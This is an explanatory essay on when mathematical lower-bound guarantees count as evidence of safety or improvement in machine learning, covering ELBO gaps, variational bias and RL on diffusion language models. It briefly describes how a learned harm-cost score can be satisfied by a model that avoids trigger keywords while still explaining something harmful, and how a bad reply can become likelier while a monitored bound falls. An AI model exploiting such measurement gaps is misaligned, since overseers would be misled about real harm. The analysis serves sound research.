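# When a guarantee about a lower bound is evidence of safety

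## What a lower-bound guarantee says and does not say

A lower bound on a quantity is a value that the quantity never falls below. Machine learning researchers often cannot calculate the quantity they want to increase. They then look for a lower bound that they can calculate, and train the model to increase that instead. Papers on language models, robots and AI safety often offer a proof of the bound as a reason to trust a method, but the proof alone supports fewer conclusions than it seems to.

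The true objective, J, is the quantity the designer wants to be high. The surrogate, L, is the computable quantity that training raises instead of J. L is a lower bound if L ≤ J for every model under consideration, and the gap at a given model is J − L. *Incremental Majorization-Minimization Optimization with Application to Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2014) treats the same difference as the surrogate's approximation error.

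Suppose a woman has no debts, €5,000 in the bank and a car worth €8,000. Her bank balance, L, is a lower bound on her wealth, J, which is €13,000. She sells the car in a hurry for €6,000, so her balance rises to €11,000 and her wealth falls to €11,000. L was a lower bound on J throughout, but it rose because the €8,000 gap between them closed.

### Policies, rewards and objectives out of reach

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or words. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) names correctness, clarity and adherence to rules as qualities a reward can score. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy to collect high reward on average, so its true objective is usually expected reward, which is the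 average reward over everything the policy might do, weighted by how likely the policy is to do it.

The reward designers intend, such as whether medical advice helped the patient, seldom exists as a program. Training therefore uses a proxy reward, often a second network fitted to human judgements, which only approximates the true reward. A proxy can score a bad reply too high, so it is not automatically a lower bound on the true reward. A guarantee based on a proxy needs a further assumption, for instance that the proxy correlates with the true reward.

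Even with a perfect reward function, the average may remain unknown, because it depends on situations the policy has not yet encountered. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls the true expected return "unknown and often unknowable". In other cases, J has an exact formula that takes too much computation to evaluate. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes models that explain each image by hidden variables. The probability of an image is an integral over all possible values of those variables, with no analytic solution or efficient estimator, so these models are trained on the ELBO, a computable lower bound on the log-probability.

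Supervised fine-tuning makes a good worked case. A developer collects good answers and trains a language model to give them higher log-probability. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this procedure maximizes a lower bound on an RL objective, and Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write out the proof. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so J is the probability of answering correctly. The training answers came from a reference policy. The proof rewrites J as an average over the reference policy's answers, in which each right answer counts with weight u, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It then replaces u by 1 + log u, which never exceeds u and equals it only at u = 1. With c for the share of the reference policy's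 answers that are right, the result is

J(new) ≥ L(new) = c + c × (average of log u over the right answers).

Suppose every question has one right answer and the reference policy finds it 20% of the time. If a new policy also scores 20%, L is 0.20 and the gap is zero. If it scores 40%, L is 0.34. If it scores 80%, L is only 0.48 and the gap is 0.32.

### Three claims from one inequality

People draw three different conclusions from L ≤ J. A *level claim* is that J is at least some stated number. An *improvement claim* is that J has gone up. An *optimum claim* is that the model with the highest L also has a high J.

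Papers tend to treat a guarantee about a lower bound as a guarantee about the quantity it bounds. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) justifies a fine-tuning objective by arguing that optimizing it essentially maximizes a lower bound on an RL objective. Qin and Springenberg use their bound to support the good performance of fine-tuning on curated data. Kingma and Welling write that raising the ELBO means "our generative model will become better", although their own equation allows the ELBO to rise solely because the gap between it and the log-likelihood shrinks. In each case the inequality is sound, but the conclusion also requires some fact about the gap.

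### The level claim and vacuous bounds

A level claim depends least on the gap between the lower bound and the true value. It needs the inequality and the value of L with every constant included, and that value must be high enough to tell us something we didn't already know.

Some safety work uses bounds in this way. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* lets the user set a performance floor and a confidence level, and calls an algorithm "safe" only if its chance of proposing a policy below the floor stays within the stated limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses another part to compute a high-confidence upper bound on unsafe behaviour. Flipping the sign turns this into a lower bound on safety. The algorithm returns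 the candidate only if the upper bound is at or below zero, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". This test does not require the candidate to beat an earlier model or to be the best available.

A vacuous bound adds nothing to what the reader already knew. The tutorial *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) applies one formula to two examples. In the first, with 100 candidate classifiers, 1,000 test cases and a best observed error rate of 26%, the formula gives a useful limit of 32.2% on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. The second is a small neural network with 100 hidden units that classifies 10,000 training images perfectly. The tutorial reports a limit of 13.58 on its error rate. The formula actually gives about 5.9 with these inputs, but either limit is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. Bounds for large networks are not always vacuous. *Non-vacuous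 Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites an informative one for a language model as large as LLaMA 2.

In fine-tuning, dropping the constant terms from a lower bound can make it useless as a guarantee about the level of performance. Zhu and colleagues state their main proposition without these terms, as J ≥ c × (average log-probability of the right answers). The shorter inequality is true and has the same gradient, so it works just as well for training. But the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the right-hand side is never above zero, and J is a probability, which is already known to be at least zero. For the policy that answers 80% of questions correctly, the full bound gives 0.48 and the shortened one −0.04.

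### The improvement claim

The test for improvement takes two lines. Since J(new) ≥ L(new), it is enough that L(new) > J(old). And since J(old) is L(old) plus the gap at the old model, that condition amounts to

L(new) − L(old) > gap(old).

To guarantee that J rose, the rise in the surrogate must be larger than the gap at the starting point. The gap at the new model does not affect this test. For the woman with the car, the gap at the start was 8,000 and the rise was 6,000, so her bank statement was not enough to show that her wealth had grown. A failed test does not show that J fell.

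Two candidate models show what goes wrong without the test. The figures are log-likelihoods, so they are negative, and higher is better.

| Model | True objective J | Gap | Lower bound L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10.0 | 0.5 | −10.5 |
| B | −9.5 | 2.0 | −11.5 |

B is better than A by 0.5 on the true objective, but A is higher by 1.0 on L. In a training run that started at B and ended at A, L would rise steadily by 1.0 while the true objective fell by 0.5. This run fails the test, because the 1.0 rise in L is smaller than the gap of 2.0 at B.

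Suppose that training from B reaches a model C with L = −9.2. L has risen by 2.3, which is more than B's gap of 2.0, so C is better than B whatever C's own gap is. J(C) is at least −9.2, while J(B) is −9.5. If training had stopped at L = −9.8, the model would have been provably better than A (a rise of 0.7 against a gap of 0.5) but not provably better than B (a rise of 1.7 against a gap of 2.0).

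The test needs J(old), which nobody can compute, but an upper bound on J(old) will do instead. Without one, operators can measure the old system's performance if it is already running. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses such a measurement. The vehicle switches to a candidate policy only if a high-confidence lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the estimated performance of the current policy. That estimate has no allowance for error, so if it is too low by chance, a policy worse than the current one can pass.

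A touching bound avoids the problem. It is a lower bound whose gap is zero at the current model, so that

J(new) ≥ L(new) > L(old) = J(old)

whenever L rises at all. Nobody has to know J(old), and training does not have to reach the maximum of L. Optimization theorists have long built algorithms on this. *A systematic optimization approach for a class of statistical inference problems* (2016) defines the surrogate by exactly these two conditions, below the objective everywhere and equal to it at the current point, and *MM Algorithms for Geometric and Signomial Programming* (2010) gives the same chain of inequalities upside down, for minimization. Simeone (2018), in *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*, explains the classic expectation-maximization algorithm this way: at each round it builds a new bound that touches the likelihood at the current parameters, and then climbs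 it. Trust-region methods in RL rest on a similar bound around the current policy, of the kind that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents.

Rebuilding the bound at each round is essential. The fine-tuning bound equals J only at the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy answers each of two equally common questions correctly 20% of the time. Partway through training, the new policy gets one right 90% of the time and the other 10%, so J is 0.50 and L is 0.28. More training brings both questions to 40%, which raises L to 0.34 but lowers J to 0.40. Both checkpoints provably beat the reference policy, whose J is 0.20, because L is above 0.20 at each of them. But the bound does not guarantee that the later checkpoint beats the earlier one, and in this example the later one is worse.

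### Measuring the distance from the base policy

Bounds of this kind loosen as the policy moves away from the point of contact, so using them requires measuring how far it has moved from the base policy. Two common measures are KL divergence and chi-squared divergence. Both use the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's actions, and chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself, minus one. Both are zero when the policies are identical. Simeone presents KL as one of the f-divergences, a larger family that also includes chi-squared.

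Because of the logarithm, KL divergence can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more common. Suppose the base policy takes some action once in a million times and the new policy takes it once in a hundred, a ratio of 10,000. The KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.08, and the chi-squared divergence is about 100. A KL limit of 0.1 would therefore allow this change, while a chi-squared limit of 0.1 would cap the action at roughly 3 in 10,000.

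Drift can hurt performance in practice. Zhu and colleagues studied dynamic fine-tuning, a variant that gives more weight to answers the model already finds likely, and proved that its bound is tighter than that of ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions, with 10,000 training examples, the variant lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average score from 31.4 to 29.2, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4. They attribute the damage to drift from the base model, and when they added a KL penalty, the score rose to 42.0. In mathematics, with a different base model, the same variant scored 27.8, compared with 16.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. The theorem about tightness was the same in both fields, so no one could have used it to predict which method would score higher in each.

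### The optimum claim

Suppose training really does find x̂, the model with the highest L, and let x* be the model with the highest J. Then

J(x*) − J(x̂) ≤ J(x*) − L(x̂) ≤ J(x*) − L(x*).

The left-hand inequality holds because L never exceeds J, and the right-hand one because no model has a higher L than x̂. The last expression is the gap at x*, so x̂ is worse than the best option by at most that gap, however large the gaps are elsewhere. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) derives this for a choice among options with uncertain average rewards. If a decision-maker picks the highest estimate, an option with very few samples can win through luck. Picking the highest lower confidence bound removes that danger, and the limit on the loss depends only on how uncertain the best option is. If the best option is poorly measured, the same argument works with any other option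 in place of x*, and shows that x̂ is worse than that option by at most that option's gap.

The claim therefore holds only if the gap is small at some good model and L is actually maximized. Training a neural network by small gradient steps does not ensure that L reaches its maximum.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a more general result for any stand-in objective, whether or not it is a lower bound. Its limit on the loss has two parts. The first is small if at least one good option is not severely underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate of any option, and a single bad overestimate is enough to ruin the choice. A true lower bound has no overestimates, which is its main attraction. For models A and B, the simple argument limits the loss from choosing A to 2.0, the gap at B. The paper's theorem also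 takes into account that L understates every model by at least 0.5, and lowers the limit to 0.5, which is exactly the loss from choosing A.

### The objective as written

All of this concerns J as written, which can differ from what people want. Sometimes the difference is technical. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes a "mismatch between what is bounded and what matters" in a popular family of statistical guarantees. These guarantees limit the average error of a whole collection of networks, but a user normally deploys only one.

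In alignment, the mismatch can be between the score being bounded and the harm it is meant to measure. Safe-RLHF, a method for training language models, maximizes helpfulness while keeping a learned "cost" score for harmfulness below a threshold. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), that cost model reacts too strongly to trigger keywords and too weakly to what a response means. A developer could correctly prove a tight bound on the expected cost for a model that avoids those keywords but still fully explains how to do something harmful.

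## How the gap changes while a likelihood bound is optimized

For most lower bounds, little is known about the gap except that it is never negative. The ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability a model assigns to its data, is better understood because its gap has an exact formula. The formula shows how training can raise the bound without improving the model, and what would rule that out.

### Latent variables and the formula for the gap

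A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to produce its output but that the data do not record. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes two tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), each either A or B. It starts with two blanks, fills one chosen at random, and then fills the other based on the first token. The latent variable, z, is the order in which the model fills the blanks, because a reader cannot tell that order from a finished output such as AA.

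The probability of an output x is the sum of p(x, z) over all values of z. Here the sum has two terms, but in a realistic model it is impractical to compute. The posterior, p(z | x), is the probability of each order given the finished output. Calculating it exactly requires p(x), so researchers instead use an approximate posterior q(z), a distribution over z that they can compute.

For every z, p(x) equals p(x, z) divided by p(z | x). Take logarithms, multiply and divide by q(z), and average over values of z drawn from q:

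log p(x) = average of log( p(x, z) / q(z) ) + average of log( q(z) / p(z | x) ).

The average to the left of the plus sign is the ELBO, and the average to the right is the KL divergence between the approximate and the true posterior. Since KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. The gap between them is the error in the approximate posterior, measured by KL divergence.

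Suppose the toy model produces AA with probability 0.50 if it fills the left blank first and 0.02 if it fills the right blank first. The probability of AA is 0.26, and its natural logarithm is −1.35 nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The true posterior probability of left-first is 96%. If q assigns 50% to each order, the ELBO is the average of log 0.50 and log 0.02, which is −2.30 nats, and the gap is 0.96 nats.

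If the model then changes so that both orders give AA with probability 0.20, the log-likelihood falls from −1.35 to −1.61, but the ELBO rises from −2.30 to −1.61. The 50/50 guess is now correct, so the gap shrinks from 0.95 to zero, which more than offsets the 0.26 drop in log-likelihood.

### Why exact expectation-maximization is safe

Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the model's parameters fixed and sets q to the true posterior. The M-step holds q fixed and changes the parameters to raise the ELBO. After the E-step the ELBO equals the log-likelihood, so any rise in the ELBO during the M-step also raises the likelihood.

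In the toy example, the E-step sets q to 96/4, which raises the original model's ELBO to its log-likelihood, −1.35. With that q, the change to 0.20 and 0.20 has an ELBO of −2.14, so the M-step would reject it, even though it looked like an improvement under the 50/50 guess.

For many models the true posterior cannot be computed, so people usually restrict q to a convenient family, such as distributions in which all the latent variables are independent (the mean-field approximation). The E-step then finds the closest member of the family and leaves a gap, so the likelihood is certain to improve only if the ELBO rises by more than that gap. If the ELBO rises by less, the likelihood may fall, in the worst case by almost the whole gap. The next E-step does not repair this, because it also stops short of the true posterior. *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series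 models*, by Turner, Berkes and Sahani, points out that alternating the steps now leads to a maximum of the bound, which need not be a maximum of the likelihood.

### A bias towards models with a small gap

Turner and colleagues worked out where the restricted version ends up in a model simple enough to solve on paper. The model has two hidden quantities, each with a value at two moments. From the first moment to the second, each quantity keeps 90% of its value and picks up a random disturbance with variance 0.19. An instrument records their sum at each moment, with noise of variance 0.43. All the distributions are Gaussian, so the likelihood and the gap have exact formulas. The data set has more than 10,000 samples, enough for maximum likelihood to recover the true parameters almost perfectly.

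In one exercise they fixed the other parameters at their true values and fitted only the noise variance. They compared three approximate posteriors, each of which ignores some of the dependence between the latent variables. The paper plots the results as curves. Solving its equations, after restoring a missing square in one of them, gives these figures:

| Dependence that q ignores | Gap at the true parameters (nats) | Fitted noise variance (truth: 0.43) |
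|---|---|---|
| Across time and between the quantities (mean-field) | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| Across time only | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Between the quantities only | 0.56 | 1.15 |

The tightest bound gives the worst estimate, nearly three times the true value, and the loosest gives the best, because the gap changes with the parameter. When the instrument is precise, for a given reading of the sum, one hidden quantity must be smaller if the other is larger. An approximation that ignores this dependence fits better when the instrument is noisy, so its gap shrinks as the noise variance increases. From the true value to the fitted value of 1.15, the log-likelihood falls by 0.12 nats per sample and the gap shrinks by 0.32, so the ELBO rises by 0.20. Ignoring the dependence across time biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The mean-field approximation ignores both dependences, and here the two errors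 happen to cancel.

For learning, the size of the gap matters less than how much it varies with the parameters. A constant gap of 100 nats would not change which parameters maximize the bound, but a gap of half a nat can move the maximum a long way if it varies.

The cancellation is unreliable. Turner and colleagues found that the best approximation depended on which parameter they fitted and on its true value. Every approximation underestimated the carry-over parameter, and mean-field, which ignores links between the quantities, did best throughout. When they fitted two parameters at once, the errors were often very large and mean-field lost its advantage. Different true values could also lead to the same fitted value, so no later correction can undo the bias. A tight bound was still a rough guide to a good approximation.

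Their companion paper, *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, gives a more drastic example, in which a model explains a signal as the sum of two hidden sources. The task is to estimate how sparse the sources are, meaning how often they are close to zero with occasional large values. The likelihood peaks at the true sparseness, but the ELBO peaks at a sparseness of zero, so a scientist who trusted the fit would report that the sources are not sparse. The restricted bound can still work better than a single best guess for the latent variables, which takes less computation. In the time-series model, using a single best guess drove the noise variance to zero, whatever the data.

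### When a tighter bound trains worse

An obvious response is to tighten the bound, which the *importance-weighted* bound does without a better family for q. It is computed by drawing K values of z from q, averaging the ratios p(x, z) / q(z), and taking the logarithm of the average. With K = 1 it is the ordinary ELBO, and it gets strictly tighter as K grows.

In a variational autoencoder, the generative network is the model itself, and the inference network takes each data point and outputs q. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) showed that a larger K can help the generative network but harm the inference network. When K is very large, the bound is close to the log-likelihood whatever q is, so improving q hardly changes it. The inference network's average gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/K, while the random error in that gradient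 shrinks only as 1/√K. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as 1/√K, so going from 1 sample to 100 reduces it by a factor of ten.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 64 samples per image. Networks trained in the standard way, on the 64-sample bound, scored −86.11 on that bound for new images. In a variant, the generative network still trained on the 64-sample bound, but the inference network trained on the average of four looser 16-sample bounds. This variant scored −85.68, so training the inference network on looser bounds improved the score on the tighter one. The problem here is noise in the gradient. It is separate from the bias that Turner and colleagues found, and both can affect the same training run.

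### Reinforcement learning on a bound that loosens

Neither of these studies involves a reward. Since 2025, researchers have also used the ELBO for reinforcement learning on diffusion language models, which write by filling in a row of blanks in a flexible order, often several at a time. The two-token toy is the smallest possible case.

The approximate posterior q of these models comes from a fixed process that hides tokens at random. Since q cannot adapt, there is no E-step, and the gap can close only if the model changes until its true posterior matches q. Ordinary pre-training moves the model toward this match by raising the ELBO on real text, and in the ideal case the gap ends at zero.

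Reinforcement learning then samples replies and gives each one an advantage, a number that is positive if the reply did better than the others to the same prompt and negative if it did worse. A policy-gradient method moves the parameters along the advantage times the gradient of the reply's log-probability. A diffusion model cannot supply that log-probability, so many methods use the ELBO instead. *GDSD* (2026) says the ELBO is attractive because hiding random tokens takes almost no compute, four samples can be enough in practice, and the calculation matches pre-training. It also warns that the ELBO's bias can make training collapse.

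Jiang and colleagues trace the problem to one line of algebra. The ELBO is the log-probability minus the gap, so

gradient of ELBO = gradient of log-probability − gradient of gap.

Part of every step therefore changes the gap. In the toy model, when AA has probability 0.50 under the left-first order and 0.02 under the right-first order, the gradient of the ELBO weights the two log-probabilities equally, at 0.5 each. The gradient of the true log-likelihood weights them at 0.96 and 0.04. A small step that raises both log-probabilities still improves the true log-likelihood. But a large network uses the same parameters for both orders, so a step can raise one log-probability and lower the other. If a change lowers the left-first log-probability by 1 unit for every 3 units it raises the right-first one, the ELBO rises at a rate of 1.0 while the true log-likelihood falls at a rate of 0.85.

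The damage is worse for replies with a negative advantage. Training lowers the ELBO of these replies to make them rarer, and one way to lower an ELBO is to widen the gap. If AA is a harmful reply and the toy example runs backwards, from 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.50 and 0.02, its ELBO drops from −1.61 to −2.30, as intended, but its probability rises from 20% to 26%. A developer who monitored only the ELBO would wrongly conclude that training had made the reply less likely.

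Jiang and colleagues call this process *double drift*. Updates loosen the bound, so the ELBO moves away from the log-probability. The looser bound makes the gradient a less accurate estimate of the direction that raises reward.

#### Right objective, wrong step

When the gap is zero it cannot go any lower, so if it varies smoothly its gradient must be zero too. A smooth touching bound thus has the same slope as the true objective at the point of contact, as well as the same value. Away from that point, the paper proves a limit on the error in the average update:

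error ≤ A × √(2 × S × average gap),

where A is the largest advantage and S limits how sharply the gap can curve as the parameters change. The square root makes this weaker than it looks. Cutting the gap a hundredfold cuts the limit only tenfold, and S is an assumed constant that would be hard to establish for a large network.

SPG, a rival method that uses an upper bound on likelihood for bad replies, has a stronger-sounding guarantee. In its ideal form, its objective is a lower bound on the original objective, and fully maximizing it also maximizes expected reward. Jiang and colleagues object that this guarantee applies only to the end of training and does not ensure that each earlier step goes in the right direction.

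A small example shows how both can be true. Three models lie along a line, with true objectives of −4, −1 and 0, and gaps of 1, 5 and 0. Their lower bounds are therefore −5, −6 and 0. The third model has the highest objective and the highest bound. But training that starts from the first model and takes small steps uphill on the bound will not move towards the second, because the bound falls in that direction, so it never reaches the optimum where the guarantee applies.

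#### Closing the gap again

The remedy in *DiPOD* is self-distillation. The model generates replies, and training then raises its ELBO on all of them, regardless of reward. The average ELBO on these replies is their average log-probability under the new model minus the average gap. The average log-probability is highest when the new model gives every reply the same probability as the old one did, and the smallest possible gap is zero. Ideally, then, the step closes the gap without changing how likely the model is to write each reply. In the toy example, the values would go from 0.50 and 0.02 to 0.26 each. AA would keep its probability of 0.26, and the ELBO would rise from −2.30 to −1.35. Self-distillation serves the purpose of the E-step by adjusting the model to fit q.

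A policy-gradient step follows. For a small enough step size η, Jiang and colleagues prove that

J(new) ≥ J(old) + (η/2) × ( (size of the true gradient)² − c² × average gap ),

where J(old) is the expected reward after self-distillation and c is a constant that covers A and S. The step is sure to help as long as the true gradient is large compared with the square root of the gap. Near an optimum the true gradient is small, and the guarantee lapses. The proof also assumes that the network is able to represent its current behaviour with a gap of zero, and that self-distillation gets close to its best possible result.

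Running self-distillation to the end before every update would be slow, so the practical version adds to each update the gradient of the ELBO on the sampled replies, scaled by a small number β. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own replies, so on average the extra term affects only the gap. This version only approximates the procedure in the theorem.

#### The experiments

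In the two-token toy example, where the gap can be calculated exactly, it grew substantially under FPO, the method that simply substitutes the ELBO. It grew less but still noticeably under SPG, and adding *DiPOD* to either method limited its growth. Jiang and colleagues then trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH500) and two kinds of puzzle, including Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table gives accuracy in percent for replies of 256 tokens.

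| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| FPO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| FPO + DiPOD | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| SPG + DiPOD | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

On Countdown, plain FPO ended with a lower score than the model it started from. Adding the term that tightens the bound raised the score from 12.5 to 75.4, with the other settings unchanged. On the mathematics problems, using the ELBO did little visible harm, and adding the same term raised scores by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

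The large gains are less reliable than they look in the table. At reply lengths of 128 and 512 tokens, SPG alone beat SPG with *DiPOD* on both puzzles. On Countdown, it scored 68.8 against 44.5 at 128 tokens and 70.3 against 55.5 at 512. The Countdown score also depends heavily on β. It was 80.1 at 0.05, but 55.5 at 0.03 and 52.7 at 0.07. Jiang and colleagues report that results can differ substantially between random seeds and that Sudoku runs tend to settle near 25%, 40% or 100%, so a single run at 97.6 may be partly due to luck.

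The language-model scores are also only indirect evidence about the gap, because it could be measured exactly only in the toy example. Runs can fail for other reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) attributes failures to a mismatch between the randomly masked replies used to compute the ELBO and the partly finished replies produced during generation. Still, a change aimed specifically at the gap stopped FPO from failing on Countdown, which is reasonable support for the view that the gap was the problem.

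A robotics experiment also provides some support. A simulated humanoid robot was trained to imitate recorded human movements, with one round of self-distillation before training. The round took about a minute and a half of a roughly four-hour run, and with it reward rose faster on all six movements.

### Cases where the gap is small

A practitioner could fairly say that the ELBO usually works. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) uses it in place of the likelihood in large-scale reinforcement learning and describes the training as stable, and plain FPO improved the mathematics scores. Both results fit Jiang and colleagues' explanation that a well-trained starting model has a small gap and that the ELBO remains a good guide as long as training stays near that model. Stable training does not show how large the gap is, though, and measuring it requires computing the true log-likelihood.

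In November 2026, Rohleff and Schropp did this in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* for a model of how patients' bodies process a drug. Their data are 10 concentration measurements from each of 12 patients who took a single dose of theophylline. Each patient has three latent variables: how fast the body absorbs the drug, how fast it eliminates it, and the volume through which the drug spreads. Standard numerical methods can easily compute a three-dimensional integral, so Rohleff and Schropp could calculate the log-likelihood and its gradient almost to machine precision.

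With the best Gaussian approximation for each patient, the gap was 0.06 nats for the whole data set. The parameters that maximize the ELBO agreed with the maximum-likelihood parameters to three digits. The gradient of the gap was small (0.048) but not zero, so the two optima do not coincide exactly.

Those figures describe an ideal approximate posterior. In practice, one neural network supplies q for all patients. With that network, the ELBO ended at −171.19 while the log-likelihood was −167.97, a gap of 3.22 nats. Restricting q to Gaussian distributions accounted for only 0.06 nats of this gap. The other 3.16 arose because the network did not output the best Gaussian for each patient, partly because it had to serve all of them and partly because its training was imperfect.

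The fitted model was nonetheless good, with a log-likelihood only 0.14 below the maximum of −167.83. The gap was more than twenty times larger than the loss in log-likelihood it caused, which fits Turner and colleagues' point about size and variation. But the ELBO would have been useless for certifying progress. To prove an improvement, it would have had to rise by more than the starting gap of 3.22, and from −171.19 it could rise by at most 3.30. Rohleff and Schropp's solution is to train the network with the ELBO but update the drug model using importance-weighted samples from the network. They prove that, under their assumptions, the updates settle near a point where the true likelihood is stationary, and that the remaining error shrinks as the number of samples grows.

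Even when the gap is zero, the guarantee covers only likelihood under the assumed model. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (Procházka, 2026) measured how much training on the ELBO reduces predictive accuracy when the model's assumptions are wrong. In its Gaussian regression experiments, the posterior is exact, so the gap is zero, but the reduction was typically tenths of a nat per prediction. For counts that vary more than the model allows, it ranged from a few nats to tens of nats. The posterior describes uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as data accumulate. It doesn't account for extra scatter in the outcomes, so the predictions are too confident.

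The drug study's direct measurement is not feasible for language models. If a model fills one blank at a time, a reply of 256 tokens has about 10^507 possible orders, too many to add up their contributions as one can for two tokens. Sampling can estimate a minimum for the gap but not a maximum. Rainforth and colleagues estimated the log-likelihood of MNIST images with a 5,000-sample bound and found that the standard 64-sample bound was 1.59 nats lower. But the 5,000-sample bound also underestimates the log-likelihood on average, so the real gap is at least that large.

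## Bounds that point the wrong way

A lower bound can show that something good is high, but to show that something harmful is low, a developer needs an upper bound, which is a number the harm cannot exceed.

Reported burglaries are a lower bound on actual burglaries. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries in a year and residents report 600. The council closes the police station, and the next year there are 1,100 burglaries and 400 reports. The lower bound fell by a third even though burglaries rose, because the number of unreported burglaries grew from 400 to 700.

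Write H for the harm, ℓ for a lower bound on it and U for an upper bound, so that ℓ ≤ H ≤ U. To show that harm is below some limit, U must be below the limit. To show that harm fell, U(new) must be below H(old). Since H(old) is usually unknown, the practical test is

U(new) < ℓ(old).

A lower bound on harm is therefore useful as evidence of how bad the old system was. In the town, the 600 reports from the first year would help prove an improvement if someone showed that the second year had at most 550 burglaries. A lower bound can also prove that a system is dangerous, since one real failure is enough. But a low ℓ is compatible with any amount of harm, and training a system to lower ℓ may only make the measurement miss more of the harm.

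### Making bad answers less likely

Reinforcement learning on diffusion language models runs into this problem whenever it penalizes an answer by lowering its ELBO. Because the ELBO is a lower bound on log-probability, raising it for a good reply raises the minimum log-probability that reply can have, but lowering it for a bad reply doesn't limit how likely that reply can become. This is why, in the two-token example, the harmful reply AA could become more likely while its ELBO fell.

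Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, proposed using a different bound for each kind of answer. For each prompt, the model writes six replies, and the advantage of a reply is its reward minus the average reward of the group. The objective they would like to raise is the average, over the replies, of

advantage × log-probability.

SPG replaces the log-probability with the ELBO for replies with a positive advantage, and with an evidence upper bound (EUBO) for replies with a negative advantage. Multiplying by a negative advantage reverses the inequality, so the EUBO gives a lower bound on the reply's contribution to the objective. Every term is then a lower bound, so their sum is a lower bound on the whole objective.

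Suppose there are just two replies:

| Reply | Advantage | ELBO | True log-probability | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Bad | −0.5 | −4.0 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

The true terms sum to −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.50. Using the ELBO for both replies gives −1.25 + 2.0 = 0.75, which is not a lower bound because it exceeds 0.50. Using the EUBO for the bad reply instead gives −1.25 + 1.3 = 0.05, which is below 0.50.

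This is a lower bound on a stand-in for expected reward. The stand-in has the same gradient as expected reward at the current policy, but SPG's bound need not equal the stand-in there, so the two gradients can differ. Jiang and colleagues show that the error in SPG's gradient depends on the gaps of both bounds, so SPG needs a tight EUBO as well as a tight ELBO.

#### Where the upper bound comes from

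The ELBO averages the logarithm of the ratio p(x, z) / q(z) over the latent variable z. The upper bound raises the ratio to a power β of at least 1, averages, takes the logarithm and divides by β:

log p(x) ≤ (1/β) × log( average of ( p(x, z) / q(z) )^β ).

With β = 1, the average is exactly p(x) and the two sides are equal. A higher β gives more weight to the largest ratios, which raises the result.

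In the two-token example, the model at first produces AA, the harmful reply, with probability 0.20 in both orders, so the true log-probability, the ELBO and the upper bound with β = 2 all equal −1.61. After the change, the probability is 0.50 in one order and 0.02 in the other. The true log-probability rises to −1.35 and the upper bound to −1.04, while the ELBO falls to −2.30. Training that lowers the upper bound would therefore work against this change. Because the upper bound equals the log-probability at the start, any fall in the bound from there would prove that AA had become rarer.

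The appendix to *SPG* uses the same two-token setting to compare the gradients. Let a be the probability that the model puts A in the left blank when the right token is already A, and b the probability that it does so when both are blank. For this one token the bounds are

ELBO = ½ (log a + log b),

EUBO = (1/β) × log( ½ (a^β + b^β) ).

The ELBO's slope is 1/(2a) with respect to a and 1/(2b) with respect to b, so it is steeper for the smaller probability. The EUBO is steeper for the larger one when β is above 1. For example, if a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the ELBO's slopes are 0.56 and 5.0, and the EUBO's slopes with β = 2 are 1.10 and 0.12.

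Making A rare requires lowering a from 0.9, but lowering the ELBO mainly lowers b, which starts at 0.1. As b approaches zero, the ELBO falls without limit, even if a stays at 0.9 and the average of the two probabilities falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. The same property helps with good replies, because raising the ELBO mainly raises the probability of the right token at the step where the model is least likely to write it.

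#### What the practical version gives up

A reply of 256 tokens has too many possible paths to compute the full upper bound. Wang and colleagues replace the average of a product over all tokens with a product of separate averages, one per token. Their theorem adds a constant to keep the result an upper bound. The constant does not depend on the model's parameters, so it doesn't affect the gradient, and they drop it.

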